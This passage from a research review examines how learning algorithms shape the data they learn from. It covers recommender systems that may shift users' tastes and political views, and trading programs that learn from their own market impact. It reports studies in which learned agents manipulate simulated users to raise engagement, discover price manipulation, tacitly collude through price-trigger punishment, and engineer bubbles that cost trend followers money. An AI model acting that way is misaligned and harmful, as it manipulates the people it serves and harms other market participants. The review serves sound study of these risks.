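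If recommendations do change tastes, some current systems have a training objective that could reward the change. But these tests measured engagement, and people may come back more often because the system has become better at finding what they already like. Luo and colleagues give this explanation for the rise in late-night viewing after the sleep reminders. Viewing could increase for either reason, so an increase doesn't establish that the system has learned to steer its users.

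### Steering simulated users

Researchers can read a simulated user's tastes directly because those tastes are numbers in a program. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use this to study "user tampering", in which a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. They call tampering learnable if the system can affect the user's interests and some change in those interests would raise its expected reward. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.

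That definition of exploiting comes close to defining learned steering precisely. It is hard to apply to a real platform because nobody can retrain the recommender on users whose interests never change in response to what they see.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning program recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, to one of five simulated users. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user who sees posts from the opposing side becomes more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

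A user might start with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from any other source. If those chances stayed the same, 30 left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. If, for illustration, showing eight right-wing posts first raised the 40% to 75%, those eight would bring 0.8 clicks on average and the remaining 22 left-wing posts would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

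The trained program spent about the first quarter of the session finding out which way the user leaned. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and switched to left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not try to polarise the centrist, whose interests it could not usefully change. It went through the same three phases with politically committed users who had not been part of the training.

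However, a much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the one with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on the polarising policy although a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But deliberate polarisation gained the program so little that a real system with noisier data might not find that policy at all. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to reach the best policy eventually, and the neural networks in large recommenders have no such guarantee.

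*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate, before a recommender goes live, how it would change users' tastes. The method trains a model on logs of what users saw and chose. The model infers each user's tastes from those choices and predicts how the tastes would develop under a different recommender. The researchers must assume how tastes lead to choices, but the model learns from the data how tastes change.

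The predictions don't identify which changes are bad, so Carroll and colleagues define some "safe shifts" and treat large departures from them as a reason to investigate. One safe baseline is the user's starting tastes. Another is the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. They then compare how much the user's chosen items are worth under the user's current tastes and under the baseline tastes. If the choices are worth 8 points under current tastes but only 2 under the baseline, the gap is 6.

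Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. They compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement, one trained for long-term engagement, and one trained for both long-term engagement and value under the two baselines. The table gives each recommender's total scores when both training and scoring had full access to the simulated users.

| Value of chosen items | Immediate | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
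|---|---|---|---|
| Under current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% over immediate training, but it did so by shifting users' tastes until they chose things they would originally have valued at slightly less than nothing. Immediate training also shifted their tastes, but less. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that celebrates a 0.02% gain in retention would disagree. When the researchers trained both long-horizon recommenders on the learned model of users, as a company would have to, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%.

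The researchers designed the simulated users so that a recommender could increase its reward by steering them. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so moving people towards those tastes raised the reward. The simulation is good evidence that long-horizon training can find and exploit such an opportunity, but it doesn't show how often real users offer one. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

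### Experiments on people

Field experiments mostly test influence, usually on political views rather than tastes in entertainment. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants on a website built to look like YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four recommendations drawn from YouTube's own. Some participants always got two recommendations from each side of the issue, while others got three that agreed with the last video and one that did not. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

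The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Views on the two issues hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, most effects were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions, of 0.03 and 0.05, both came from one experiment on the minimum wage. A fourth experiment, which assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, also found little change in attitudes.

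This is evidence against large and immediate influence on these two issues. The researchers set the slant themselves, so the study did not test for an incentive to steer or for learned steering. They also found that YouTube's real recommendations led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones. But they collected those recommendations after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so earlier versions may have behaved differently.

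Reordering a real feed for a week had a clearer effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed. Some users saw 91% fewer such posts than a control group, and others saw 23% more.

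People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American opinion. The margins of error are wide, though, and the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4. Anger and sadness changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the researchers found no difference in emotions in the survey afterwards.

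The longest and largest of these experiments found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative ranking algorithms with the normal feeds of X, Facebook and Reddit. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension during a six-month period around the 2024 election. Some algorithms, for example, promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable sources. Together, the algorithms reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones.

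Both experiments give evidence that feeds influence their users, but little sign that X benefits from hardening people's views. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes when they showed people more or fewer hostile posts. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than milder political ones, although political posts in general drew more than other posts. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people with an alternative feed spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X but less time on Facebook and Reddit.

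The simulated tampering also depended on opposing posts making people more partisan. Piccardi and colleagues cite some field experiments in which more exposure to the other party's content increased polarisation and others in which it reduced polarisation. A program that relied on this effect with real users might therefore make them less partisan.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to keep to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events than those who did not switch. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's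 president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change measurably.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. If people keep following such accounts after the algorithm is off, they still see much of the same content in the chronological feed. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

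This experiment comes closest to learned steering, because a deployed algorithm changed people's views and increased engagement. But the change in views may not have caused the increase. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so a system optimised for immediate engagement could have promoted them even if changing people's views did nothing for engagement. Staff could also have set weights that favoured certain posts. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

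### What counts as a changed preference

Carroll and colleagues treat a preference as whatever explains a person's choice at a given moment. They acknowledge that this leaves out long-term preferences, and that people may not have fixed preferences at all. For example, someone might watch clips until two in the morning and regret it the next day. The watching and the regret show different preferences, but a recommender's log contains only the watching.

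One practical reply is to look at what people choose when the algorithm is not choosing for them. Gauthier and colleagues used the chronological feed, which shows only accounts the user follows. The share of posts from conservative accounts in this feed was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched to the algorithm than among those who had not, a relative increase of 60%. The accounts people follow don't fully measure what they want, but these choices still affect what they see without the algorithm's ranking.

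Even an accurately measured change in a user's tastes may be welcome. Few listeners would want protection from a recommender that introduced them to jazz, for example. Carroll and colleagues recognise that penalising every departure from a user's starting tastes would discourage such discoveries. Their natural baseline allows for some change, but it uses random recommendations, which are an odd model of life without recommenders because people also learn about music from friends and from searching. They chose random recommendations as a practical substitute for a user who could consider everything available, and they accept that the baseline will flag some harmless changes.

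Krueger and colleagues try to hide the incentive to change users' tastes, so that they don't have to judge each change. A feed with no reward for changing tastes could still introduce someone to jazz, but only because the person was likely to enjoy the recommendation, not because jazz fans are more profitable. But a recommender without this incentive can still change users' tastes. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender trained for immediate engagement also moved users far from their starting tastes.

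Another objection is that the measured effects are often small or brief. But experiments that switch off an algorithm may find no effect because people have already changed, as the results on X suggest. Stray and colleagues also expect larger effects if a platform changed the feed for everyone, because creators would adapt their posts and users would affect one another. Their experiment did not test this prediction.

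Another reply is that a platform can detect much smaller effects than outside researchers can. A simple comparison of two groups of 2,500 people will usually miss an effect below about 0.08 standard deviations. In an earlier test of its long-horizon model on a live-streaming feed, Kuaishou compared more than 20 million users, a fifth of the total, with the rest, which is enough to detect effects about a hundred times smaller. A company that selects models by such tests could therefore favour one that changes its users slightly, and nobody outside could detect the change. An effect that small would hardly matter to an individual unless it accumulated over years, and the longest of these experiments lasted six months.

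## A trading algorithm that learns from prices it moves

A recommender may need months to change someone's tastes, but a trading program can move a price with one order. A purchase uses up the cheapest offers, and other traders may raise their prices once they notice the demand. Because of this effect, called market impact, a program that learns from prices learns partly from its own orders. The effect is easiest to follow when only one program is learning.

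### Learning from fills

A fill is the completion of all or part of an order at a recorded price. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006) ran the first large-scale test of reinforcement learning on this kind of data. Their program had to sell 5,000 or 10,000 shares of Amazon, Nvidia or Qualcomm within two or eight minutes. At fixed intervals it withdrew its unfilled order and offered the remaining shares at a new price. Shares offered at a low price would sell at once, while a high price might bring in more money or no sale at all. The program sold any shares left at the end for whatever buyers were then offering.

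The program measured the cost of each fill against the midpoint between the best buy and sell prices at the start. It learned backwards from the deadline, when it had no choice to make. For the interval before that, it tried every price and added the cost of the resulting fills to the lowest expected cost from that point on. It averaged all trials so far to get each estimate, a method close to Q-learning with a learning rate that shrinks as trials accumulate.

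The researchers trained the program on 12 months of order-book records and tested it on another six. Using only the time left and the number of shares left, it cut costs by 27% to 36% compared with a simpler strategy of posting one order at a well-chosen price and selling any unsold shares at the deadline. Adding information about the order book raised the saving to 50% or more.

### What replayed records leave out

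During training, the program's sales had no effect on the simulated market. After each sale, the simulator continued with the historical order book. This shortcut let the researchers try every price and every number of remaining shares on the same stretch of data. In the tests, they kept the effects of the program's orders in the book, and the savings remained. But everyone else's orders still came from the historical record, so other traders couldn't respond to the program.

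*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) distinguishes the direct impact of using up other traders' orders from the indirect impact of those traders' reactions. Recorded data can reproduce only direct impact.

Suppose the pension fund's algorithm trains on replayed data. It buys 5,000 shares and has 35,000 left to buy. The sellers in the record don't react, because the purchase never happened in the real market. Live sellers might notice the demand and raise their prices by two cents, which would add $700 to the cost of the remaining shares. The replay omits this cost, so large early purchases look cheaper than they are.

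Once the algorithm trades live, its fills reflect both kinds of impact. But the feedback is selective, because the log doesn't include what a smaller purchase would have done to the price. Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, avoid this problem by training their program in a simulated order book that reacts to its orders. The rates at which simulated traders place, cancel and fill orders depend on how many shares are waiting at each price.

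The researchers run their simulator with settings estimated from trading in France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012. By their formulas, a purchase that uses up the best offer raises the midpoint price by about 0.8 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest price step), and the price falls back by about 0.1 ticks at the next event in the order book. The trained program beat standard execution methods in this simulator. Its success in a live market would depend on whether traders there react as the simulated ones do.

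All these programs try to get a good price compared with the price at the start. Their own impact on the price counts as a cost, so learning about it leads them to trade more carefully. A program that judges a share by its recent return can instead mistake a price rise it caused for a reason to buy more.

### A Q-learner among rational investors

Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, analyse a mathematical model of a market with one risky asset, which pays a fluctuating dividend, and one large trader, a Q-learning algorithm. The other investors are rational and can predict how the Q-learner's demand will change.

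The Q-learner keeps one value for buying and another for selling. If the asset's return is R, buying would have earned R and selling would have earned −R, so the program updates both values whichever action it took. There is therefore no selective feedback in this model. The program's holding depends on Q, the value of buying minus the value of selling, which changes as follows:

new Q = (1 − α)Q + 2αR

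If the learning rate α is 0.1 and Q is zero, a return of 1 raises the value of buying by 0.1 and lowers the value of selling by 0.1, so Q becomes 0.2. As Q rises, the algorithm's holding goes from almost −1 share, a bet that the price will fall, to almost +1.

Good news about the dividend raises the price, and the resulting return raises Q. The program buys more, which raises the price further and adds to the return from which it is learning. Without the Q-learner, volatility in this market is constant and returns are unpredictable. With it, volatility is

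(σ/r) / (1 − 2αΠ′)

where σ is the volatility of the dividend, r is the interest rate, and Π′ is the amount by which the price rises when Q rises by one. If 2αΠ′ is 0.5, the program doubles volatility, and if it is 0.8, volatility is five times as high. Volatility increases with the learning rate and with the Q-learner's share of the market. It is highest when Q is near zero, because the program's holding is then most sensitive to a change in Q.

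Returns also become partly predictable, because price movements tend to reverse. When the program's demand has pushed the price up, further purchases earn less, so Q falls back and the program gradually sells. A higher learning rate strengthens short-term reversals but makes them fade sooner. A larger Q-learner also strengthens them but has little effect at longer horizons.

As 2αΠ′ approaches 1, volatility grows without limit, and at 1 no finite price would match supply with demand. The learning rate must therefore stay below 1/(2Π′). But Π′ itself depends on how the rational investors trade. Banerjee and Szydlowski prove that an equilibrium exists in which Π′ always stays low enough to satisfy this condition.

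Higher volatility does not necessarily make the other investors worse off. In the basic model, they always gain on average because they can predict the Q-learner's trades and profit at its expense. In an extended version, they also trade to offset risks elsewhere in their finances. In the main example, three quarters of them want to reduce their exposure to the asset and one quarter want to increase it, so the price falls. The Q-learner learns that buying at this low price is profitable. Its purchases help the sellers and hurt the other buyers, who now compete with it. The average gain across investors rises with the Q-learner's size, even though volatility also rises.

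This result depends on the example's numbers and on investors understanding the program well. The prediction about volatility has some indirect support. Banerjee and Szydlowski cite research on 42 stock exchanges in 37 countries, which found that more algorithmic trading increased short-term volatility. But that research covered algorithmic trading in general, so it does not show that learning was the cause.

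### A toy model with a threshold

A much simpler toy model shows how the amount of money behind a program can determine whether the program is stable. The model has three rules.

- The program keeps an estimate, q, of the share's return per period and holds kq shares. With more capital, k is larger.
- The realised return is f + λ × (the change in the program's holding). Here f is the return that has nothing to do with the program, and λ is the price impact of each share it buys.
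- After each period, the program moves q a fraction α of the way towards the realised return.

Suppose α is 0.2 and f is normally zero, but one piece of news adds 100 basis points (one percentage point) to one period's return. The estimate rises from 0 to 20, and the program buys. If λk is 2.5, this purchase raises the price by 2.5 × 20 = 50 basis points, half as much as the news did, and the next estimate is 20 + 0.2 × (50 − 20) = 26. If λk is 5.5, the purchase raises the price by 110 basis points, more than the news did, and the next estimate is 38.

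| Periods after the news | Estimate if λk = 2.5 | Estimate if λk = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 26 | 38 |
| 4 | 18 | 54 |
| 8 | −0.4 | −23 |
| 11 | −1.5 | −76 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 106 |

The estimates start to fall because the program's purchases raise the return only while it is buying more. When its buying slows, the return drops below the estimate, so the program sells, and its sales push the return below zero. With λk at 2.5, the swings nearly die out within 18 periods. With λk at 5.5, each upswing is about twice as large as the one before.

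The product αλk is the size of the return the program causes by reacting to a surprise, divided by the size of the surprise. Disturbances die out when it is below 1, as in the first case (0.5), and grow in widening swings when it is above 1, as in the second (1.1). If α is 0.2 and the product is above about 2.1, they instead keep growing in one direction.

Giving the program 2.2 times as much capital is enough to raise 2.5 to 5.5. Its code, goal and learning rate stay the same, so the program could look stable in a trial with a small sum and become unstable with a larger one. The same can happen without new capital if other traders leave the market, because each order then moves the price further. Halving the learning rate to 0.1 would lower the product to 0.55 and make the program stable again with the larger sum.

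In a real market, limits on the program's holdings would stop the swings from growing indefinitely, and other investors would probably trade against the swings. The swings also earn the program nothing if each order fills at the average of the prices before and after it, because the gains and losses from the program's own impact then cancel out whenever its holding returns to zero. The program keeps trading only because its learning rule treats the price rise during its own purchases as evidence about the share.

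### Learning to profit from one's own impact

The gains and losses cancel because price impact in the toy model is proportional to order size. In real markets, large orders usually move prices less than proportionally, which can create an opportunity for manipulation. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a program could find it. In their simulated market, an order ten times as large moves the price permanently only 1.26 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell in fewer, larger orders that push it down by less. Each order also has a temporary cost that rises with the square of its size, so selling everything at once would be too expensive.

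The program traded over 21 steps and had to start and finish with no shares, so it could not profit just by holding a rising asset. At moderate volatility, it learned to manipulate prices profitably without any knowledge of how the market worked. It also did better than a method that knew the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters from the same amount of data. At low volatility the other method did better, and at high volatility random price movements kept both from detecting the opportunity.

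*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates a market with one institution and 20,000 small investors who follow recent price trends. The simulation uses the square-root rule that many studies find for large orders, under which an order ten times as large moves the price 3.2 times as far. A search method modelled on evolution tuned the institution's neural network for profit over 2,000 trading days. The trained network repeatedly built up a holding, pushed the price up, sold, and waited for the price to recover, in cycles of about 222 days. The researchers had built the opportunity for these cycles into the market and made it unusually strong.

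In a simplified mathematical version of this market, sustained cycles appear only when the institution's capital exceeds a threshold, as in the toy model. But the cycles disappear when impact is proportional to order size, whereas the toy model swings under that kind of impact. The toy program keeps revising its estimate from returns it helps to cause, while the institution's policy is fixed after training and steers towards a target holding. The threshold αλk = 1 therefore applies to the toy program's learning rule, and engineers cannot use it as a general safety limit.

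### How profitable patterns weaken

A program that trades on a real pattern in prices also weakens it. Suppose a signal shows that a share is 60 cents too cheap, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by one cent. A lone trader who understands this makes the most money by buying 30,000 shares. This raises the price by 30 cents and leaves a profit of 30 cents per share, or $9,000 in total. Buying more would reduce the profit on every share.

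Suppose five traders find the same signal. Each considers only how its own orders affect its own profit, so each buys 10,000 shares. Together they raise the price by 50 cents, leaving a gain of 10 cents a share and a profit of $1,000 each. A lone trader's orders would halve the gain per share available from the pattern, and competition from four rivals reduces the remaining gain by two thirds.

If the lone trader is a program that refits its forecasts without accounting for its own effect on prices, it will record gains of 30 cents after such signals. It will then buy less, and the gains will grow again. Its forecasts are self-defeating, like the navigation app's.

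In *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (2025), Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino studied this weakening with reinforcement learners built on neural networks. They simulated the markets for ten US shares, including IBM and Coca-Cola, and estimated the demand of ordinary investors from institutions' holdings between 1982 and 2021. Returns are partly predictable because company characteristics and investor demand tend to drift back towards their usual levels. The learners did not know this at the start, and chose how to divide their wealth between one share and a riskless asset.

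The table uses their results to compare the effect of a single trader growing with that of rivals arriving. A trader's size is its wealth as a percentage of the share's total market value. The figures are averages over the ten shares, recalculated from the paper's comparisons.

| Learning traders | Predictable part of return variance | Average return per period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | – |
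| One, size 1% | 12.2% | 3.7% |
| One, size 5% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| One, size 10% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Five, size 1% each | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| Five, size 2% each | 7.6% | −1.8% |

Even without rivals, a single trader weakened the patterns, and its return fell from 3.7% to zero as it grew. It learned something about its own impact. When its size rose from 1% to 10%, it cut the average share of its wealth in the stock by 28 percentage points, but a trader with full knowledge of the market would have cut it by 37 points.

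At a total size of 5%, a single trader reduced the predictable part by 2.9 percentage points, and five traders reduced it by 4.1. Capital mattered more than the number of traders on this measure. Rivals affected profits more, partly because each trader's exploration during training adds noise to the prices the others learn from.

These comparisons are between separate markets, so they do not show a pattern fading over time within one. The rivals also discovered the patterns for themselves. Copying a successful trader would still have added capital to the same trades, but probably faster.

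These causes are much harder to separate in real markets. Gufler and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to work out from market data alone how AI traders affect one another, because nobody can observe the same market without them. Goldstein (2026) likewise gives limited data as the reason for studying such traders in simulations. A real strategy may stop making money because it has grown, new rivals have appeared, the economy has changed, or the original pattern was a coincidence. The firm running it knows the size of its own orders, so if those have stayed the same while profits have fallen, it can rule out its own growth as the cause.

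## Several learning algorithms in one market

In the earlier example of a share that was 60 cents too cheap, five traders each bought 10,000 shares and earned $1,000. If each had bought only 6,000, they would have raised the price by 30 cents instead of 50 and earned $1,800 each. But any one of them could then have made $3,240 by buying 18,000 shares while the other four kept to 6,000. Experiments with people suggest that groups rarely sustain this restraint unless they can talk to each other, and competition law usually treats those talks as an offence. Dou and colleagues tested whether Q-learning programs would learn the restraint without any agreement or way to communicate.

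### The simulated market

The study builds on Albert Kyle's 1985 model of informed trading. In each period, traders buy and sell a new asset that expires at the end of the period, when everyone learns its value. The asset roughly resembles an option contract in its last hours. Its value is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The market has four kinds of participant.

- Informed speculators know the asset's value before they trade. The baseline has two, both Q-learning programs.
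- A noise trader buys or sells a random amount for reasons unrelated to the value, such as a need for cash.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset. They buy when the price is below the usual value of 1 and sell when it is above. They stand for pension funds that hedge risks, for instance, or small investors who trade on price charts.
- A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and the noise trader, but not who sent which part. It sets a price that keeps its own inventory small and stays close to the asset's likely value, and it re-estimates its pricing formula from the last 10,000 periods.

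The baseline has many information-insensitive investors, and the price rises almost exactly in proportion to the combined order, by 0.002 for each unit. Suppose prices are in dollars and orders are in shares, and the asset is worth $2 this period instead of the usual $1. The table shows what two speculators, A and B, would earn on average.

| | A's order | B's order | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
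|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 167 | $1.67 | $55.60 | $55.60 |
| Cartel | 125 | 125 | $1.50 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| A breaks ranks | 188 | 125 | $1.63 | $70.30 | $46.90 |

When both order 167 shares, neither can earn more by changing only its own order, which makes this the competitive benchmark. Orders of 125 give the highest combined profit, so they are the cartel benchmark. Dou and colleagues place the programs' profits between the two with a score:

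Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the speculators' average profit, πᴺ is the competitive profit and πᴹ is the cartel profit. The score is 0 for competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. With two speculators, a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than competitors do, and speculators can get most of that gain by ordering slightly less than competitors would. If A and B both order 146 shares, halfway between the competitive and cartel order sizes, they score 0.75.

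Each program sees the asset's current value, its value in the previous period and the previous price, but not its rival's orders or profits. It chooses among 15 order sizes, which run from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. Because this range is narrow, two programs that picked among the 15 at random would score about 0.68. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of learned restraint.

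### Profits in quiet and noisy markets

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each setting. A session could end only once neither program had changed its policy for a million periods in a row. The researchers varied the standard deviation of the noise trader's order from well under one share to about 150.

Profits stayed above the competitive level throughout, but they fell and then rose again as noise increased. At a low noise level of 0.1, the average score was about 0.75, which meant profits roughly 10% above the competitive level. At a noise level of 100, the score was about 0.7. Goldstein, summarising the same results in 2026, finds collusion at low and high noise but not in between.

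Each program earned about 54 per period in both markets, but the losses were divided differently among the other investors. In the quiet market, information-insensitive investors lost the whole 108. In the noisy market, they lost 88 and noise traders lost 20. Restraint also makes the price less informative. In the example, $1 of news moves the price by 67 cents under competition, but by only 58 cents with orders of 146 shares.

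### Punishment through the price

In the quiet market, the programs learned something close to a price-trigger strategy, which the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984. Every trader holds back as long as the price stays near the level that restraint would produce. If the price moves well beyond that level, the traders take this as a sign that somebody has traded more, and they all compete for a while before returning to restraint. In the example, abandoning restraint earns A an extra $7.80 once. If the same news recurred, each later period of competition would cost A $6.90 compared with the cartel. Two such periods would be enough to outweigh the gain, even at the programs' discount factor of 0.95.

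The programs can arrive at this pattern without any reasoning about each other. Dou and colleagues explain it in three steps.

1. Early in training, both programs choose mostly at random. Against a rival that trades at random, large orders earn more on average than small ones, whatever the last price was. Both programs therefore come to rate large orders highest in every situation.
2. As exploration fades, both place large orders nearly every period, and the price moves a long way each time. Most of their experience now comes from placing large orders after a large price move. This earns only the competitive profit, so the estimated value of being in that situation falls.
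3. After a small price move, a large order still looks best at first. But it leads to a large price move, which the table now values less, so each update lowers its estimate. The estimates for small orders hardly change, because the programs rarely place any. Eventually a small order has the highest estimate. Once both programs place small orders, the price stays near normal, both earn more, and further updates confirm the choice.

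After a large price move, though, large orders still have the highest estimate. This leftover preference is what punishes a program that breaks ranks.

The researchers tested the explanation by interfering with trained programs. In one test, they added a surprise noise order that moved the price against the speculators. When the order was 0.25% of a typical speculator's order, the programs did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more heavily in the next period, by similar amounts in each case, and reacted more weakly one period later. In another test, the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period. It gained at its rival's expense, then both traded heavily and earned less than usual.

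The most informative test removed the previous price from the programs' inputs. The punishment disappeared and the score fell to zero, compared with 0.68 for random choice. The programs had learned to compete once they could no longer react to each other, so their weak competition in the quiet market was not caused by which orders were permitted or by a failure to find better ones.

Price-trigger collusion works only if the price reveals what rivals did. Heavy noise hides their orders. Their orders are also hard to detect when the market has few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders it receives, which brings the price closer to the value that the available information supports. A speculator who trades heavily gives its information away and loses its profit, so speculators keep their orders small relative to the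 noise, and the price mostly reflects the noise trader's orders. Dou and colleagues prove that price-trigger collusion cannot survive in either kind of market, even among perfectly rational speculators.

### Chance losses and smaller orders

Programs in those markets still earned more than competing traders would, because they learned from unlucky results to avoid large orders. With noise of 100, a typical noise order moves the price by 20 cents. That changes the profit by about $33 on an order of 167 shares and by $25 on an order of 125, but the larger order earns only about $7 more on average when the rival orders 125 shares, and its advantage is smaller when the rival orders 167.

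Suppose the noise trader happens to buy heavily several times when a program places a large order. The program pays too much, so it lowers its estimate for large orders and switches to smaller ones. Selective feedback then keeps the low estimate in place, as it did for video B. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because further results correct an estimate that is too high, as they did for video A. Large orders have more variable profits, so a run of losses is more likely to make the program abandon them for good. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, by analogy with cutting too many branches off a tree.

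The programs end up acting as if they disliked risk, although nobody programmed them to. Since both avoid large orders, both earn more than they would in competition. When the researchers forced one program to trade heavily for a period, its rival did not respond, and the first program then went back to its usual order. Markets with few information-insensitive investors produced the same behaviour at both noise levels the researchers tested.

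The paper calls the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". These labels are a little misleading, because the programs use the same learning rule in both. The routes differ in how much a program can learn from a price or a profit before it stops experimenting.

### Programs that plan ahead

Ordinary Q-learning adjusts its estimates after each outcome. A planning program also uses a model of how its present actions will change later conditions. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which several planning programs trade in a market with trend-following investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs in this market can trade against mispricing only up to a limit.

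Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $102. Two programs buy heavily together and push the price to $104. Trend followers also buy and raise it to $108. The programs then sell to them, and the price falls back to $102. Investors who bought near the top lose money, much of it to the programs.

This scheme is harder to maintain than simple restraint. At $108, each program would gain by selling just before the other, so the plan both preferred at $100 no longer suits either. Punishment is also weak when no large bubble forms, because a rival then has little profit to withhold. The simulated programs still learned to create and exploit bubbles, both upward and downward, without communicating. They did this when trend following was strong, using a more elaborate form of price trigger.

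Goldstein reports that ordinary Q-learners did not produce the same exaggerated rise and fall in prices. When the planning programs sold together, the reversal resembled a crash, according to Goldstein. The programs can therefore cause larger price swings as well as make prices less informative. This harm depends on a steady supply of trend followers. If those investors also learned from their losses, the bubbles would probably shrink, as other profitable patterns do when traders adapt to them.

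Manipulators can also target the way other programs learn. In a simulation presented at JOIM (2025), an investment-management conference, better-informed learning programs moved prices and created local bubbles, so less informed programs learned the wrong lessons from the market. The less informed programs were misled through what they learned, rather than through a fixed rule about trends.

### Neural networks that sell the same share

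Q-learning tables are simple, and they might collude for reasons that do not apply to larger systems. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) tested programs built on neural networks in an execution task where two programs must each sell 100 shares in ten steps. The price starts at $10, and every sale lowers it for both.

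If both programs sell ten shares per step, each loses $13 to price impact, which is the lowest cost they can achieve together. But a program can gain by selling before its rival has pushed the price down. In the competitive benchmark, each sells about 19 shares in the first step and four in the last, at a cost of about $13.66. Perfect cooperation would save each program about 5% compared with this benchmark.

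Programs that received only the current price, their remaining shares and the time stayed close to the competitive benchmark. Redesigning the network to give the price more influence made no lasting difference. Programs that also received a record of recent prices and their own trades beat the benchmark much more often, though they did not reach full cooperation. As in the Q-learning market, beating the benchmark depended on information about recent events.

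In one variant of the experiment, programs fixed their whole schedule in advance, so they could not react to each other. They still beat the benchmark when each program's immediate price impact applied only to its own sales. Their schedules nearly matched the competitive solution to the other version of the game, where the impact applied to both programs' sales. Researchers who looked only at costs could have mistaken this result for cooperation.

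Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, therefore looked for punishment directly. They trained ten pairs of programs with memory, using a different learning method and 40,000 practice sales per pair. All ten pairs had lower costs than the competitive benchmark. They then trained a new program to exploit the pairs' average schedule, and forced one program in each original pair to make the new program's first trade. The other program in the pair sold faster over the next four steps. The program forced to deviate lost more from this response than it would otherwise have gained.

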